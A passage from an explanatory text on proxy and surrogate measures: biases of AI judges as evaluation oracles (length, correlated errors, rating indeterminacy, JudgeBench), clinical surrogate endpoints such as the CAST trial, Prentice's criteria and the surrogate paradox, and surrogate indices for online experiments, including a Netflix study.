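One way to look for a common cause is to use the suspected cause as a proxy and see how well it does. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, testing eight scores meant to flag a language model's wrong answers against seven automatic checks of correctness. When the check measured similarity to a reference answer, the length of the answer did about as well as the purpose-built scores. When an AI judge decided what was correct, length came last. Of the checks, the AI judges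 agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues proved that independent errors in the check only add noise, whereas errors that correlate with a score systematically raise or lower its measured performance.

Another test holds the suspected cause fixed. The partial correlation between proxy and oracle, given length, is

$$r_{SO\cdot L} = \frac{r_{SO} - r_{SL}\, r_{OL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SL}^2)(1 - r_{OL}^2)}}.$$

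In the example it is 1 for the proxy that measures quality and 0 for a proxy that is length plus a little independent noise. Tiwari used the same adjustment to check judges. This adjustment can remove too much, though, since some answers are longer because they contain details the user needs.

Researchers can also choose test items so that the suspected cause does not predict the oracle's answer. In the data behind *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, annotators had preferred the longer answer about 70 per cent of the time. *JudgeSense* used equal numbers of items in which the longer and the shorter answer had won, and always picking the longer one then scored 51 per cent. In an earlier version, the annotators had been unanimous on 54 per cent of the items in one group but only 16 per cent in the other, so a judge that was better at close calls would have looked biased about length.

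Many common causes are harder to identify than length. For example, two metrics measured on the same users share chance fluctuations, and two language models may have learned the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge makes the same mistake. This is a particular risk when a stronger model serves as the oracle for a weaker one.

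Finding such errors requires labels from a more trustworthy source, which can also help correct them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as $10 / (1 + 9 \times 0.21) \approx 3.5$ independent judges. A simpler warning sign is that judges agree with each other more than with the human labels, as they did in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). Noise in the human labels can produce the same pattern, so this sign alone doesn't prove that the judges share errors.

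### Questions with more than one right answer

A comment may be toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare making raters pick a single answer in such cases (forced choice) with asking for every answer they consider reasonable (a response set).

Suppose 40 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless and 20 could be either. Human raters who must pick one label call those 20 harmless. Judge A calls them toxic but gets the other 80 right, so it agrees with the raters on 80 comments. Judge B calls the 20 harmless but misses ten of the clearly toxic comments, so it agrees on 90 and looks better by this measure. But if a platform wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, it can ask each judge for a response set, which lists every label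 that could reasonably apply to a comment. Judge A can then find all 60 comments the platform wants to remove, and Judge B at most 50.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can determine raters' response sets from their forced choices only if the task has an option for every combination of answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both yes and no are reasonable. Without these options, infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same forced choices.

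They then tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each judge rated every item ten times in each format. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a probability that a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this probability over the range they had estimated for the judges. For each measure of agreement, they picked the judge that scored best and checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was.

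On the toxicity task, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with the human ones. The human response sets come from a model, so this result shows how wrong a ranking could be under a plausible assumption about people. The assumption matters because selecting judges by forced-choice measures gave worse results as the assumed probability rose. A team can replace the assumption with data by asking raters for both a forced choice and a response set on a small sample. In the experiments, collecting both for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

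Raters can also agree about the qualities of two answers and still prefer different ones. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked AI judges to compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate qualities. Judges who picked different overall winners still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the comparisons of individual qualities. For instance, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific. But judges who picked different winners agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64 per cent of the time, and when they disagreed about that, one of them may have been wrong.

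### JudgeBench, a test with an answer key

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) test judges on questions with known answers, so they do not have to rely on preferences. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept those it answered both correctly and incorrectly. This produced 350 pairs of correct and incorrect answers: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers in each pair, a judge could not rely on differences in style between models. A second model checked the automatic grading to remove answers that had failed only because of their format.

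Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 50.9 per cent with a simple prompt and 56.6 per cent with one that asked it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a guessing rate of 50 per cent, but a judge that guessed separately in each order would be right both times on only 25 per cent of pairs. The best model, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, scored 80.9 per cent.

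Models judged the pairs of answers about as well as they solved the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 per cent as a judge and 64.6 per cent as a solver. When Tan and colleagues built new pairs from Claude's right and wrong answers, its score as a judge fell to 44.8 per cent. A model that gets a question wrong may therefore be a poor oracle for other models' answers to it.

Newer models have nearly solved the benchmark. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6 per cent, a difference of about three pairs. That study scored verdicts differently, and GPT-4o reached 66.7 per cent in it, so part of the rise comes from the scoring method. Smaller judges still vary widely. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports 76.4 per cent for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 61.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B, a general model four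 times as large. Always choosing the longer answer scored 46.7 per cent, slightly below chance.

The choice of oracle can change which judge looks best. Among the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth for agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A team that wants to catch wrong answers would be making a mistake if it chose this judge because of its MT-Bench result.

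### What to record about an oracle

Before using an oracle, a team should write down who or what produces the labels. For people, this includes their expertise, their instructions and how many of them rate each item. For a model, it includes the version, prompt and settings, and whether the proxy belongs to the same family of models.

The team should also record how often the oracle agrees with itself, separately for clear and close cases, and what changed between the repeats. If better-qualified raters are available, they can check a sample. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of AI judges' bias towards their own answers, a more expert team relabelled 210 items, and the regular annotators' accuracy against those labels averaged 91 per cent.

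Finally, the record should state what the oracle does not measure. A user's preference does not reflect factual errors the user didn't notice. JudgeBench's answer key covers correctness but not clarity or tone, so a judge with a perfect score on it could still prefer explanations that are hard to follow.

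## Replacing an outcome when treatments are compared: criteria from clinical trials

A surrogate endpoint can track patients' health closely and still give the wrong sign for a treatment's effect on it, because the treatment may change how the surrogate relates to health. Cardiologists learned this from a trial that was stopped early in 1989.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients who have many of these extra beats are more likely to die, so doctors hoped to prevent deaths by suppressing them. The FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because of their effect on heart rhythm (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000, *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*).

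The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Its patients had recently had a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour and felt few or no symptoms. Each first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine while doctors used a portable recorder to check whether the extra beats became less frequent. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients entered the main phase, which randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked or a placebo. The drug had therefore already improved the surrogate, the rate of extra beats, in every patient compared.

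In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count, after an average of ten months, of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The risk of death was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs.

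| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The investigators continued testing moricizine in a second trial, which they also stopped early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

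Most of the excess deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, but according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* those data showed no sign of the danger. Without a placebo group, it is easy to blame a death caused by the drug on the patient's heart attack.

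### Prentice's definition and criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a surrogate endpoint as one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The definition always refers to particular treatments. Prentice noted that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs.

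To make the definition usable, Prentice proposed two criteria. Let *T* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, and let *f* stand for a probability distribution. Prentice wrote the criteria for death rates that change over time, but in a simpler form they are

$$f(Y \mid S, T) = f(Y \mid S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(Y \mid S) \ne f(Y).$$

The second only requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, which any sensible surrogate does. The first is conditional independence. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient had must tell us nothing more about the outcome. Under that condition,

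$$f(Y \mid T) = \int f(Y \mid S = s)\, f(s \mid T)\, ds.$$

The treatment appears on the right only in the distribution of *S*. If it leaves that distribution alone, it leaves the outcome alone too.

Conditional independence is a strong requirement. If a cancer trial uses the complete disappearance of a tumour as a surrogate for survival, patients whose tumours disappeared must have the same death rate under both treatments, which rules out a difference in deadly side effects. The death rate must also be the same under both treatments for patients whose tumours remained, and it won't be if one treatment partially shrinks more of those tumours.

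Prentice found a harder problem in breast cancer screening, where the candidate surrogate was a diagnosis of advanced cancer. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women have the same risk after the diagnosis. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

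Adding measurements to the surrogate can help. If a cancer tends to recur in different organs under two treatments, for example, researchers can record where it recurs as well as whether it does. The surrogate index applies the same idea by combining several short-term measurements to predict a long-term outcome. Prentice was still "somewhat pessimistic" and pointed to a large prevention trial in which lower blood pressure, lower cholesterol and less smoking had not brought the expected drop in deaths from heart disease.

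A single trial also cannot confirm the condition. The usual check is to adjust for the surrogate and see whether any treatment effect on the outcome remains, but a small trial can easily miss one. Laurence Freedman and colleagues therefore suggested reporting the proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains, which is one minus the adjusted effect divided by the unadjusted one. Buyse and colleagues calculated this for two large ovarian cancer trials and got 134 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 73 to 195), which exceeds 100 per cent because the treatment effect changed sign after the adjustment. In a trial of a treatment for failing eyesight, the interval ran from −19 to 141 per cent, which is too wide to be useful.

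### An effect on the surrogate with no effect on the outcome

Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, showed that if conditional independence holds, a treatment that affects the outcome must also affect the surrogate. Trials that rely on surrogates need the converse, that a treatment that affects the surrogate also affects the outcome, and conditional independence does not guarantee this.

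The invented figures below show how this can happen. At each level of blood pressure, the risk of death is the same in both groups, so conditional independence holds.

| Blood pressure | Risk of death | Share of control patients | Share of treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Normal | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| High | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The drug cuts the share of patients with high blood pressure from 80 to 20 per cent, yet 20 per cent of patients die in each group, because the benefit to patients whose pressure becomes normal exactly offsets the harm to the others. If the risk of death at the lowest blood pressure level were 40 per cent, the drug would raise the death rate from 21 to 24 per cent.

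Prentice had seen this gap and assumed that effects do not cancel out exactly. He expected this assumption to be harmless in most cases but wanted researchers to justify it. Effects cannot cancel out when the surrogate has only two levels, because moving patients from the riskier level to the safer one must then reduce deaths.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve the surrogate but worsen the outcome, even when patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. *Criteria for surrogate end points* calls this the surrogate paradox and shows that several earlier formal definitions of a surrogate allow it.

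A simple case needs only one side effect. Higher values of *S* and *Y* are better, *T* is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and the treatment raises *S* by 1. The outcome is

$$Y = S - 2T + \text{noise}.$$

If the average control patient has *S* = 5 and *Y* = 5, the average treated patient has *S* = 6 and *Y* = 6 − 2 = 4. The treatment improves the surrogate by 1 but worsens the outcome by 1. Within each group, patients with one more point of *S* have one more point of *Y* on average. Without the noise, the correlation within each group would be 1, and the treatment would still worsen the outcome by 1.

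A trial that measured both endpoints would show that treated patients have outcomes 2 points worse than control patients with the same *S*. A later trial that measured only *S* would appear successful. Something similar probably happened in CAST, where the drugs suppressed the extra beats but seem to have caused more dangerous rhythms through another mechanism.

Hidden causes make matters more complicated. Let *U* be a patient's general fitness, which nobody measures, and suppose

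$$S = T + U, \qquad Y = S + U.$$

The treatment acts on the outcome only through the surrogate, and it improves both by 1. Yet conditional independence fails. Since $U = S - T$, the outcome is

$$Y = 2S - T,$$

so among patients with the same *S*, the treated ones do worse by 1. A treated patient with *S* = 6 has a fitness of 5 and owes the last point to the drug, while a control patient with *S* = 6 has a fitness of 6. Comparing patients at equal *S* sets less fit treated patients against fitter controls. Fitness also misleads anyone who predicts the treatment effect from the slope within each group, which is 2, when the true effect is 1.

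The criterion can also hold when part of the effect bypasses the surrogate. If the treatment in this example added another point to *Y* directly, then *Y* would equal 2*S* in both groups, and *S* would correctly predict the full effect of 2. Satisfying the criteria therefore does not prove a causal path through the surrogate, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* also points out.

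With a small change, the hidden cause alone produces the paradox. If $Y = -0.5S + 2U$, raising *S* harms patients, but fit patients have high values of both *S* and *Y*, so the two rise together within each group. The treatment raises *S* by 1 and therefore lowers *Y* by 0.5.

A drug can also lower *Y* on average when its average effect on *S* and the average effect of *S* on *Y* are both positive. Suppose a drug raises *S* by 1 in 80 per cent of patients, and each extra point of *S* lowers *Y* by 0.5 in those patients. The drug doesn't change *S* in the other 20 per cent, for whom an extra point would raise *Y* by 3. The average effect of the drug on *S* is then +0.8, and the average effect of an extra point of *S* on *Y* is +0.2, but the drug lowers *Y* by 0.4 on average.

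The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele turned these dangers into three questions, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends that researchers ask. Could the treatment harm patients other than through the surrogate? Could a common cause explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Are the patients whose surrogate the treatment changes the same patients for whom the surrogate affects the outcome? The answers depend mostly on biology.

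### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Statistical conditions can rule out the paradox. Write $\mu_1(s)$ for the average outcome of treated patients with surrogate value *s*, and $\mu_0(s)$ for that of control patients. The treatment does not worsen the average outcome if

- $\mu_0(s)$ never falls as *s* rises;
- for every value *s*, the share of patients above it is at least as large in the treated group as in the control group;
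- $\mu_1(s) \ge \mu_0(s)$ for every *s*.

With $S_1$ and $S_0$ for the surrogate values in the two groups, the proof is one line:

$$E[\mu_1(S_1)] \;\ge\; E[\mu_0(S_1)] \;\ge\; E[\mu_0(S_0)].$$

The first step uses the last condition, and the second step uses the other two. The left side is the average outcome with treatment and the right side is the average without it.

The blood pressure example violates the first condition, because patients whose pressure is too low do worst. The drug with the side effect violates the last condition, but so does the harmless example in which the treatment acts only through *S* and improves *Y*. A violation therefore doesn't prove there is a paradox.

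Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, raise a more practical objection. Researchers can check such conditions only in an old trial that measured both endpoints, and the relation between them may differ in the new one. To examine how much it would have to differ for the treatment to do harm, they generate many plausible alternatives to the old curves $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, apply them to the surrogate values in the new trial, and count how often the predicted effect on the outcome is negative. If, for example, both curves in the old trial were $\mu(s) = s$ and the new drug raises *S* by 1, the drug does harm only if the treated patients' curve has dropped by more than 1. Whether such a large drop is plausible depends on how far the analyst lets the curves move, and one old trial gives little evidence for setting that limit.

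No patient is both treated and untreated, so a trial cannot show how a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome are related in individual patients. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the transformation of the surrogate that performs best in the worst case consistent with the data. When the data cannot rule out harm, the method gives the surrogate little or no weight, but its predictions are weaker when the surrogate is in fact sound.

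### Comparing effects across many trials

The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Buyse and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure of how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome. Researchers can estimate this if many earlier trials measured both.

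The method begins by estimating two treatment effects in each trial *i*, namely $\alpha_i$ on the surrogate and $\beta_i$ on the outcome. The statistician then calculates two separate measures of association. The patient-level $R^2$ is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients, after removing differences between trials and between treatments. The trial-level $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the effects themselves:

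$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha_i)\,\operatorname{Var}(\beta_i)}.$$

A surrogate's patient-level and trial-level associations with the outcome can differ by any amount. For example, four drugs might raise the surrogate by 1, 1, 2 and 2 points and change the outcome by −1, 3, 0 and 2. The correlation between those effects is zero, so a fifth drug's effect on the surrogate would not help predict its effect on the outcome. Yet within each arm of each trial, the surrogate and the outcome could be perfectly correlated across patients. Conversely, a blood test with large random errors may be a poor guide to one patient's outcome and still predict the difference in outcomes between two large groups. A doctor judging whether a particular patient is getting better therefore needs the patient-level association, while comparing two treatments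 requires the trial-level one.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials that compared two drug combinations in 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, and the outcome was survival. Four trials are too few for this analysis, so they split the two largest into treatment centres, which gave 50 units. The $R^2$ was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the patient level. They concluded that progression could replace survival in this disease, but that this would save little time, since most patients died within a year of progression.

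The 0.94 could partly reflect random imbalances between treatment groups. Some centres had only a handful of patients, and if one group happened to have healthier patients, both progression time and survival would be longer in that group. This pushes the two estimated effects in the same direction and can create a correlation even if the true effects are uncorrelated. A model that separates this noise from real differences gave a similar value, 0.95, but its standard error was 0.10 instead of 0.02. All the centres compared the same two drug combinations, so the data provide little evidence about a drug that works differently.

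In the second example, the surrogate was the same measurement as the outcome, taken earlier. The patients had macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys central vision, and doctors tested their sight six months and one year after treatment began. Across 36 centres, the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.69 and the patient-level $R^2$ was only 0.48. Buyse and colleagues rejected sight at six months as a surrogate for sight at one year.

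The trial-level $R^2$ can depend on how the analyst divides the data. In *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) examined a symptom scale for schizophrenia as a surrogate for doctors' overall impression of their patients. In one version of the model, $R^2$ was 0.96 when the units were the five trials and 0.59 when they were the 176 doctors who treated the patients. Five points can lie close to a line by chance, and estimates from doctors with two or three patients each are very noisy.

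Researchers have since extended the approach to thousands of candidate surrogates at once. In *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026) screened gene activity as a surrogate for the antibody response to flu vaccines. With so many genes, some will look like good surrogates by chance, so they recommend choosing the genes on one set of data and testing them in combination on another.

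### Predicting the outcome of a new trial

Once the earlier trials have given a line relating the two effects, a new trial needs to measure only the surrogate. If its effect on the surrogate is $\alpha_0$, the predicted effect on the outcome is

$$\bar\beta + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha_i)}\,(\alpha_0 - \bar\alpha),$$

where $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$ are the average effects in the earlier trials. Buyse and colleagues used the two large ovarian trials to predict the result of a smaller one with 274 patients. Adding a third drug had lengthened the time to progression by about 28 per cent. The model predicted a 19 per cent gain in survival, and the trial itself showed 15 per cent. The prediction was close, but its margin of error was wide enough to include no gain at all.

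That margin has three sources. The new trial measures its effect on the surrogate with some error, the earlier trials estimate the line with some error, and true effects on the outcome would scatter around the line even if both were known exactly. Enlarging the new trial reduces only the first. The scatter has variance $(1 - R^2_{\text{trial}})\operatorname{Var}(\beta_i)$, which no amount of data can remove.

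The surrogate threshold effect, which Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse introduced in 2006, expresses all this as a target. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate at which the whole prediction interval for the effect on the outcome lies above zero. Take a line on which each point of surrogate effect predicts half a point of outcome effect, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around it, and ignore errors in estimating the line and the new effect. The lower end of the 95 per cent interval is $0.5\alpha_0 - 1.96 \times 0.3$, which reaches zero at

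$$\alpha_0 = \frac{1.96 \times 0.3}{0.5} \approx 1.18.$$

A new drug must improve the surrogate by more than 1.18 points before anyone can predict a benefit with that confidence. If earlier drugs improved it by 0.3 to 0.8 points, the surrogate is of little practical use. Molenberghs and colleagues want the threshold to lie well within the range of effects found in earlier trials.

The threshold can be more informative than the trial-level $R^2$, which also depends on how much the surrogate effects varied across the earlier trials. In this example, $R^2$ is 0.74 if those effects have a standard deviation of 1 and 0.92 if the standard deviation is 2. The scatter around the line is the same in both cases, so the threshold is too.

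The statistician Stuart Baker has proposed five criteria for deciding whether a new trial may rely on the surrogate. Two come from a line through the origin, so that no effect on the surrogate predicts no effect on the outcome:

1. The extra patients must be worth the time saved. Predicting an effect is less precise than observing it, so a trial that relies on the surrogate needs more patients. With a multiplier of 1.6, it needs 1,600 patients where a trial of the outcome would need 1,000.
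2. The prediction separation score must exceed 1. This is the difference between the largest and smallest effects predicted for the earlier trials, divided by the width of the prediction interval in the middle of their range. A score below 1 means that the surrogate can barely tell the best of the earlier treatments from the worst.
3. The new treatment must work by a biological mechanism similar to that of the earlier ones.
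4. Doctors must respond to the surrogate as they did before. If a new follow-up treatment is available for patients whose cancer progresses, the old relation between progression and survival may no longer hold.
5. Serious side effects must be unlikely after the time when the trial measures the surrogate.

The last criterion is the hardest to check, because a trial that ends when the surrogate is measured collects no data on what happens afterwards. In CAST, the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats before the main phase began, but the excess deaths from disturbed heart rhythms continued throughout that phase.

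### Approving a drug before its outcome is known

Hsiao and colleagues compare two drugs that were approved on surrogates and turned out very differently. The FDA approved Jardiance for type 2 diabetes in 2014 because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later a trial showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. Patients got the drug earlier than they would have if the FDA had waited for that result, although the result does not show that lower glucose protected them. The FDA later approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared plaque from the brain. According to Hsiao and colleagues, later results showed no effect on patients, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

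Two cases are too few to give a success rate. An average over many drugs, such as the 14 per cent of surrogate-based cancer approvals with a later proven gain in survival, is weak evidence about the next drug. Trial-level evidence for the particular surrogate and class of drugs is a better guide.

Waiting for the true outcome can also harm patients. During the AIDS epidemic, patients were dying and early results with the drug zidovudine were impressive, so researchers began to use counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and later viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, instead of waiting for illness and death. Molenberghs and colleagues note that there were serious doubts about both markers. CD4 counts failed to capture the whole effect of treatment, but the FDA still accepts viral load. In some trials, the outcome cannot be observed at all. Yellow fever does not circulate in Europe,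 so a European vaccine trial cannot count infections, and Hughes and colleagues cite antibody levels as the substitute.

The case for early approval depends on how likely the drug is to work and whether the survival trial continues after approval. As a rough calculation, suppose the trial would take three years, and the drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if it works and cause 500 a year if it does harm. Approving it now would save 3,000 lives if it works and cause 1,500 deaths if it does harm, provided that the trial continues and the regulator withdraws a harmful drug when it ends. Early approval then saves lives on average if the chance that the drug works is above one in three. If approval means that nobody finishes the trial, and a harmful drug would stay in use for ten years and cause 5,000 deaths, the chance has to be above 62.5 per cent.

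Regulators can correct an early approval only if someone measures the outcome. The FDA approved the lung cancer drug gefitinib in 2003 because it shrank tumours. Two placebo-controlled trials then found no significant gain in survival, and in 2005 the agency restricted it to patients who were already taking it and seemed to benefit. For trials of cancer screening, *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* recommends a surrogate only where it would make the trial substantially shorter, smaller or cheaper, and advises researchers to keep counting cancer deaths even then.

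## Choosing a short-term metric from past online experiments

Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials from which to estimate trial-level association, the link between a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome. Online businesses have far more experiments. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but a typical one lasts between three days and three months, which is too short to show the effect on a north-star metric such as activity six months later. Companies therefore use the experiments that did measure the north star to choose a faster metric for the rest:

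1. Collect past experiments that measured both the north star and the candidate metrics.
2. In each experiment, estimate the effect of the product change on every candidate and on the north star.
3. Rank the candidates by how closely their effects follow the north-star effects across experiments.
4. Work out which past changes the winning metric would have launched, and what those changes did to the north star.

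Past experiments are rarely a representative sample. Teams tend to end ordinary tests early if the effect is very large in either direction, so few of the experiments that run for a long time are large successes or obvious failures. A metric that works for one class of experiments may also fail for another. One workshop participant described a team that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts engagement on day 60 as it did before.

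### The surrogate index

A company with too few long experiments can use ordinary records to learn how short-term outcomes predict long-term ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two datasets. The first is an experiment that recorded the treatment and several short-term outcomes *S*, but not the long-term outcome *Y*. The second contains *S* and *Y* for people outside the experiment. Both may include background characteristics *X*. The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome of people with given short-term outcomes and characteristics,

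$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s,\, X = x],$$

which the researcher estimates from the second dataset. The researcher then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares its average between the treated and control groups.

Suppose a school system wants to know whether smaller classes will raise the graduation rate. In old records, the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted gain in the graduation rate is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points.

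The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that treatment is effectively random among people with the same background characteristics, which a randomised experiment guarantees. Surrogacy means that Prentice's conditional independence holds for the short-term outcomes taken together. Comparability means that people with the same short-term outcomes and background characteristics have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both datasets.

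Nobody can check surrogacy with these two datasets, because neither records both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Even if the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes, surrogacy can fail when a hidden cause affects both the short-term and long-term outcomes, as patients' fitness did in the clinical example. For an online business, one such cause is how much free time users have. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) examine how the estimated effect changes if the treatment and the long-term outcome remain related after accounting for the short-term outcomes.

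Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme in California that tracked participants at four sites for nine years. They set aside the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and the record of who had received training at the other three. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data came close to the programme's actual nine-year effect on employment at Riverside, and its standard error was 35 per cent smaller than that of direct measurement. It is smaller because the index leaves out variation in later employment that the first six quarters do not predict. But the standard error does not account for a failure of surrogacy, so a badly biased index can still have a narrow confidence interval. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies of the same kind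 of programme.

An index can also help decide whom to treat. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the index produced estimates of the average effect that, after the first month, were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A targeting rule trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

### Two weeks of data against two months at Netflix

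Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked a simple index against 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms. The index predicted the long-term outcome, a metric's daily average over 63 days, from the same metric's values on the first 14 days, with a fitted weight for each day. They call this an auto-surrogate, because the predictor is an early version of the outcome itself. They fitted the weights on either the same users' behaviour before the test or another test in the same area.

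The index and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time, but agreement on launches was lower. Suppose Netflix launches every change with a significantly positive effect. Of the changes it would launch based on the index, 79 per cent would also launch based on the 63-day measurement. Using the index would identify 65 per cent of the changes that the 63-day measurement would lead Netflix to launch. The paper's abstract reports these figures as "79% and 65% recall", but its main text makes clear that the first is precision. None of the changes Netflix would launch based on the index was significantly harmful at 63 days.

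Overall agreement can be this high because most tests show no significant effect, and those changes would not be launched under either method. The invented counts below for 1,000 arms have the same precision and recall.

| | Index recommends launch | Index does not |
|---|---|---|
| 63-day measurement recommends launch | 65 | 35 |
| 63-day measurement does not | 17 | 883 |

The two methods agree on 948 arms, or 94.8 per cent. A rule that never launched anything would agree with the 63-day measurement on 90 per cent of them, but its recall would be zero.

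Agreement is just as uninformative when every change should be launched. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) split the data from an advertising trial into 50 simulated tests, and the long-term outcome favoured launching in all 50. Three proxies agreed with the long-term outcome every time, but so would a rule that always launches. One of the three agreed even though its effects had a correlation of about −0.16 with the long-term effects.

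The Netflix figures depend on a noisy benchmark. Some of the launches that the index missed may have looked good at 63 days only by chance, and some of its extra launches may have been real improvements. The comparison also favours the index because the first 14 days make up 22 per cent of the 63-day average and come from the same users, so a chance difference between the groups in those two weeks affects both results.

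Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing makes up for the missed launches. With a recall of 65 per cent, a company needs about 1/0.65 = 1.54 times as many tests to find as many improvements, and moving from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many tests. This assumes that extra tests require few resources, that the additional ideas are as good as the first, and that the missed improvements are worth as much on average as the ones found. Extra tests would not help find improvements that take longer than two weeks to show up, because the index would miss them each time.

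### When the long-run effect has the opposite sign

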